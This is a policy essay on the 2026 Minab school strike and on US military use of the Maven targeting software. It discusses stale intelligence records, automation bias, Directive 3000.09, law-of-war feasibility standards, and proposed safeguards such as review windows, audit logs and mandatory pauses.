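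Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the causes in September 2026, drawing on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. The school building had once belonged to the base. By 2017 new walls and separate entrances appear to have separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as a military facility.

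One American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool wasn't connected to the military's main targeting database, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike. A US official gave the Associated Press much the same account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources also told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence.

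The Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody on any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Staff then loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. These users made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound, when Maven may never have been built to give such warnings.

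Outsiders can verify the satellite images, the website and most of the names of the dead, but every account of what happened inside Central Command comes from unnamed officials. In late November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, although officials who spoke to Bloomberg had called the report nearly complete for months. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible, but a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was, and that the attack was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is likely, given how US forces use Maven, but he stated it only as his belief.

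### Who was to blame

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. It has since added a feature that looks for such faults, so the check was evidently possible, but the Pentagon may never have asked for it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them.

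Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list the US had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti concludes that AI probably would not have made this error. That may be true of image-comparison software, but Maven received the same false record and recommended the site.

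Kevin Baker made a related case in a Guardian essay, excerpted in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*. He traces the error to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that nobody had updated when the building became a school, and he holds people and institutions responsible. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an account that combines the two explanations, in which the error began with the outdated entry and passed through a fast, software-supported process without enough human review.

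These accounts are compatible. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, and the officials Bloomberg cites add that some of their colleagues then relied on Maven to catch what they had missed. The dispute is mostly about which failure to call the cause. Albergotti's headline, which clears AI altogether, appeared six months before Bloomberg reported the over-reliance.

More time may not have saved the school. Another hour would not have helped a reviewer who had only the old record and an old photograph, but a reviewer instructed to search a public map could have found the school in a few minutes. Staff could have made that search months before the war. Bloomberg's sources do say, however, that the pace of the first day left less time for further confirmation.

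Even without the staff cuts, ten people at Central Command could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day, but they might have helped earlier by keeping records accurate. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, which cover schools and hospitals. He also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts removed a chance to correct the error, which was years old by then.

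### Somalia and Syria: Maven's first years

Armed forces bombed the wrong buildings long before AI, so finding out whether software makes such errors more or less common requires comparing many strikes with and without it. Somalia allows a rough comparison because US forces there began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that The Intercept co-published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares the two years on either side of that date.

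Airwars counted 64 US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52, but most of the increase in total deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths.

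The rise in the rate could be due to chance. Even if every death were independent, numbers this small would be consistent with anything from a fall of about 16 percent to a doubling. Deaths in air strikes come in clusters, which makes the estimate even less certain.

The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia during 2017, which is another obvious explanation for the increase in strikes. At least half of the earlier period therefore fell under the stricter rules, and all of the later period under the looser ones. Looser rules should produce more strikes, and probably more deaths per strike, with or without Maven. The military also keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't compare those with the rest. The timing matches the Airwars headline, which links Maven's introduction to increased civilian harm, but the figures better support Shabibi's narrower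 claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria where Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a farm labourer they were driving home, lost his right arm.

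The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that the men were civilians returning from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR investigated. If he is right, Maven correctly found a vehicle, and a person then mistook it for a threat. Without the software, the men might have driven past unnoticed.

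## What do the rules require, and would they protect judgment?

Neither the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons nor the law of war sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. The policy barely applies to software that only recommends targets. The law covers whatever tools an army uses, but it leaves commanders a lot of room to decide how much checking is practicable.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

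The policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A munition that patrols a road looking for one type of truck is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the type and the road.

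Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous sometimes depends on how crews use it. A missile that finds its target after launch is semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely to find only the target they picked. With looser procedures, the same missile could count as autonomous. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions but keeping their structure.

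Weapons of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Scharre, writing for his think tank, CNAS (2023), notes that the Pentagon kept this wording from the previous version. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. There is a case for leaving "appropriate" undefined, since a crew defending a ship against missiles has less time to deliberate than staff planning a strike on a depot. But without a definition, the Pentagon can call almost any amount of judgment appropriate.

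The requirement also concerns design, so a system meets it if operators could spend an hour on each target, even if their commander gives them a minute. Other provisions come closer to regulating conduct. For example, the armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment, and anyone who uses the weapons must do so with "appropriate care".

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite this nonexistent requirement. Yet a Pentagon official told CNN in 2026 that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, a statement reported in both Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That statement may describe how US forces have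 worked so far, but the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets.

The directive requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, that it will stop or request further input. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

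Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The exempt weapons must still go through testing.

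### Software that only recommends targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so whether it covers Maven depends on what counts as part of a weapon system. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that use software to point out possible targets or prioritise selected ones, as long as an operator decides what to attack. If Maven's image recognition were part of a particular armed drone, the directive would cover it but would not require senior review. Because Maven is a separate platform that serves many weapons, it seems to fall outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

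In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee backed a bill that would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. His comment suggests that the directive does not govern such software in practice today.

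Extending the directive might have helped at Minab. It requires an interface to show which actions the system will perform and which it leaves to the operator, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. Some users at Central Command wrongly expected Maven to warn them about stale records, and a clear interface could have corrected them. But the directive would not have given reviewers more time on the first day.

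A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee goes further, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would write the judgment standard into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Liang called the bill's path through Congress uncertain.

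On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. It also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what would offset any reduction in testing or in commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

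The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but the Pentagon's directives website still has the January 2023 text. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it. It has disclosed little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### What "feasible" means when the attacker sets the pace

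The law of war puts duties on people, whatever software they use. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and they may not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian, they must call off the attack. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross considers the duties customary law, which binds every state.

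"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew under missile attack can check very little, and the law allows for that. The word is harder to apply when the commander has created the hurry. One could argue that the pace is itself a military circumstance, because hitting 1,000 targets on the first day stops the enemy from moving its launchers, and that only brief checks are practicable at that pace.

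But the duties also fall on planners. They decide how much checking will be practicable later when they set the length of the first day's list and the number of reviewers. If only the final hours counted, an army could reduce its legal duties by dismissing its reviewers. Staff could have looked up the Minab site at any time before the war, so the rush of the first day doesn't show that checking it was infeasible.

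Better software should also raise the standard. Once a program can compare old and new satellite images of a thousand sites overnight, that comparison is practicable, so a commander needs a reason to skip it.

A reasonable mistake still does not break the law. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators in the Minab case would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. If it was, a commander could have lawfully approved a strike on a school. This standard protects judgment only if investigators are willing to call a hurried approval unreasonable.

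The duty to weigh civilian harm is stricter in one respect, because it applies to each attack. Israeli officers described a ceiling of 15 or 20 civilians for every junior militant, which fits badly with that duty, though the army says it assesses every strike individually. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo follow such duties through the stages of targeting in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025). They argue that software influences these assessments well before anyone approves a strike, and that its speed and scale can erode the care they need. A rule that only requires a person to approve the strike would not address most of these effects.

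### International efforts

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. NATO's principles, like the American directive, refer to "appropriate" levels of judgment.

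The group met again in March 2026, days after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cited that decision as a reason for governments to act urgently. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. The talks concern weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so a treaty on those weapons would not cover Maven, the Gospel or Lavender.

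The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

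Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is a man would meet even a written requirement that humans be involved.

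### Remedies for lost time and for automation bias

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. Legislators could apply the same idea to target lists. If each target required at least 30 minutes of review, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 teams working for 24 hours. A commander with ten teams would have to find more teams or strike fewer targets that day. Missile defence would need an exemption, and the directive's list of defensive weapons could define it.

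A minimum review window restores lost time but does little else. A reviewer who trusts the software can simply wait for it to end, and a reviewer given a false record is no better off with half an hour than with a minute.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner, Burtell and Rudner, 2025) focuses on how armed forces use the software. It advises them to keep each system within a clearly defined scope, pay attention to the data behind it, and train operators to recognise its limits. Scope and data matter most when software has filtered what the reviewer sees, while training is meant to counter automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with training being effective, but they can't establish that it is. A simpler measure would be to have analysts record their own identification before the software shows them its label, as participants at West Point did, although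 this takes longer.

Logs could show whether people are actually reviewing targets. If an army recorded how long each reviewer spent on a target and how often they rejected one, investigators wouldn't have to depend on anonymous officers. As Liang describes them, the records in the Senate bill cover how a system selected a target but not how a person reviewed it.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret, however. A reviewer who rejects one target in a hundred may be careless, or may have been given an accurate list. Airport security gets around this problem with software that inserts images of fake weapons into x-rays of real luggage, so that supervisors can count how many the screeners catch. An army could similarly test its reviewers in an exercise by adding a school labelled as a barracks to the target list.

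### Independent reviewers and mandatory pauses

Reviewers from outside the targeting staff can bring in evidence that the software did not select. Even a small team can check a random sample of the target list months before a war. If 1 percent of the records are wrong, a sample of 300 from a long list has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. A commander would then know that the list needs work, but not which other records are wrong. Commanders also have to respond properly to the result. The Israeli army took a sample of Lavender's output, found that one name in ten was wrong, and then let officers skip the individual checks.

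In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a mandatory pause in using the relevant system for comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. He takes the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has recommended something similar, including retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality.

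A pause comes too late for the people already killed, and it doesn't give the reviewer of the next strike more time or information. It could still give commanders a reason to protect both, because they would otherwise lose a tool they depend on. Much would depend on who decides whether the evidence is credible. The US military has still not officially accepted responsibility for Minab, so a rule that required its admission would not have suspended anything. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon specialist on civilian harm, told ProPublica that there is "zero accountability". Suspending Maven would also have left the false record in the database, where planners using older methods could have found it.

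### The military objection

Delay can also lead to deaths, because a missile launcher that leaves before anyone approves the strike may fire on a city that evening. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran Central Command before Cooper, said in 2026 that the command had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours "dynamically". If many of those targets were about to move, a half-hour minimum would have let some escape. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls could lead to missed opportunities and will be hard to loosen promptly as the software improves.

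A rule could allow for fleeting targets by requiring a shorter check when a target could soon move or do harm. Commanders would be tempted to label everything urgent, so someone would have to audit the labels. Surprise attacks are harder to allow for, because even a fixed headquarters is worth more as a target before its staff have left. But surprise only affects the hour of the strike, so the headquarters can be checked in the weeks before.

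### Can AI check the targets?

Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and adding more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven platform. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more open-source information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a person has to fix a false record at its source.

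An invented example shows how such a check could help. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 8 of those along with 5 percent of the correct ones. Ten teams working for 24 hours could spend about four hours on each of the roughly 58 flagged targets, compared with 14 minutes each if they reviewed all 1,000. The other two wrong targets would go unreviewed.

The result depends on the software's detection rate. If it flagged only 3 of the 10 errors, and reviewers approved everything else, 7 would get through. If the reviewers could have caught half the errors without the software, only 5 would have got through. Users at Central Command made this kind of mistake when they took the absence of warnings from Maven as reassurance, and a tool that does issue warnings gives people more reason to make it.

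A check is more likely to help if it uses evidence that the recommendation did not, such as a public map or a school's website, and if the reviewer can open that evidence. That evidence can then give the reviewer their own reason to refuse the recommendation. A green tick based on the same database would be another output the reviewer had to take on trust. Central Command has taken the better approach by adding outside sources, but it has not published how many errors the new tools catch or what its reviewers do when no warning appears.
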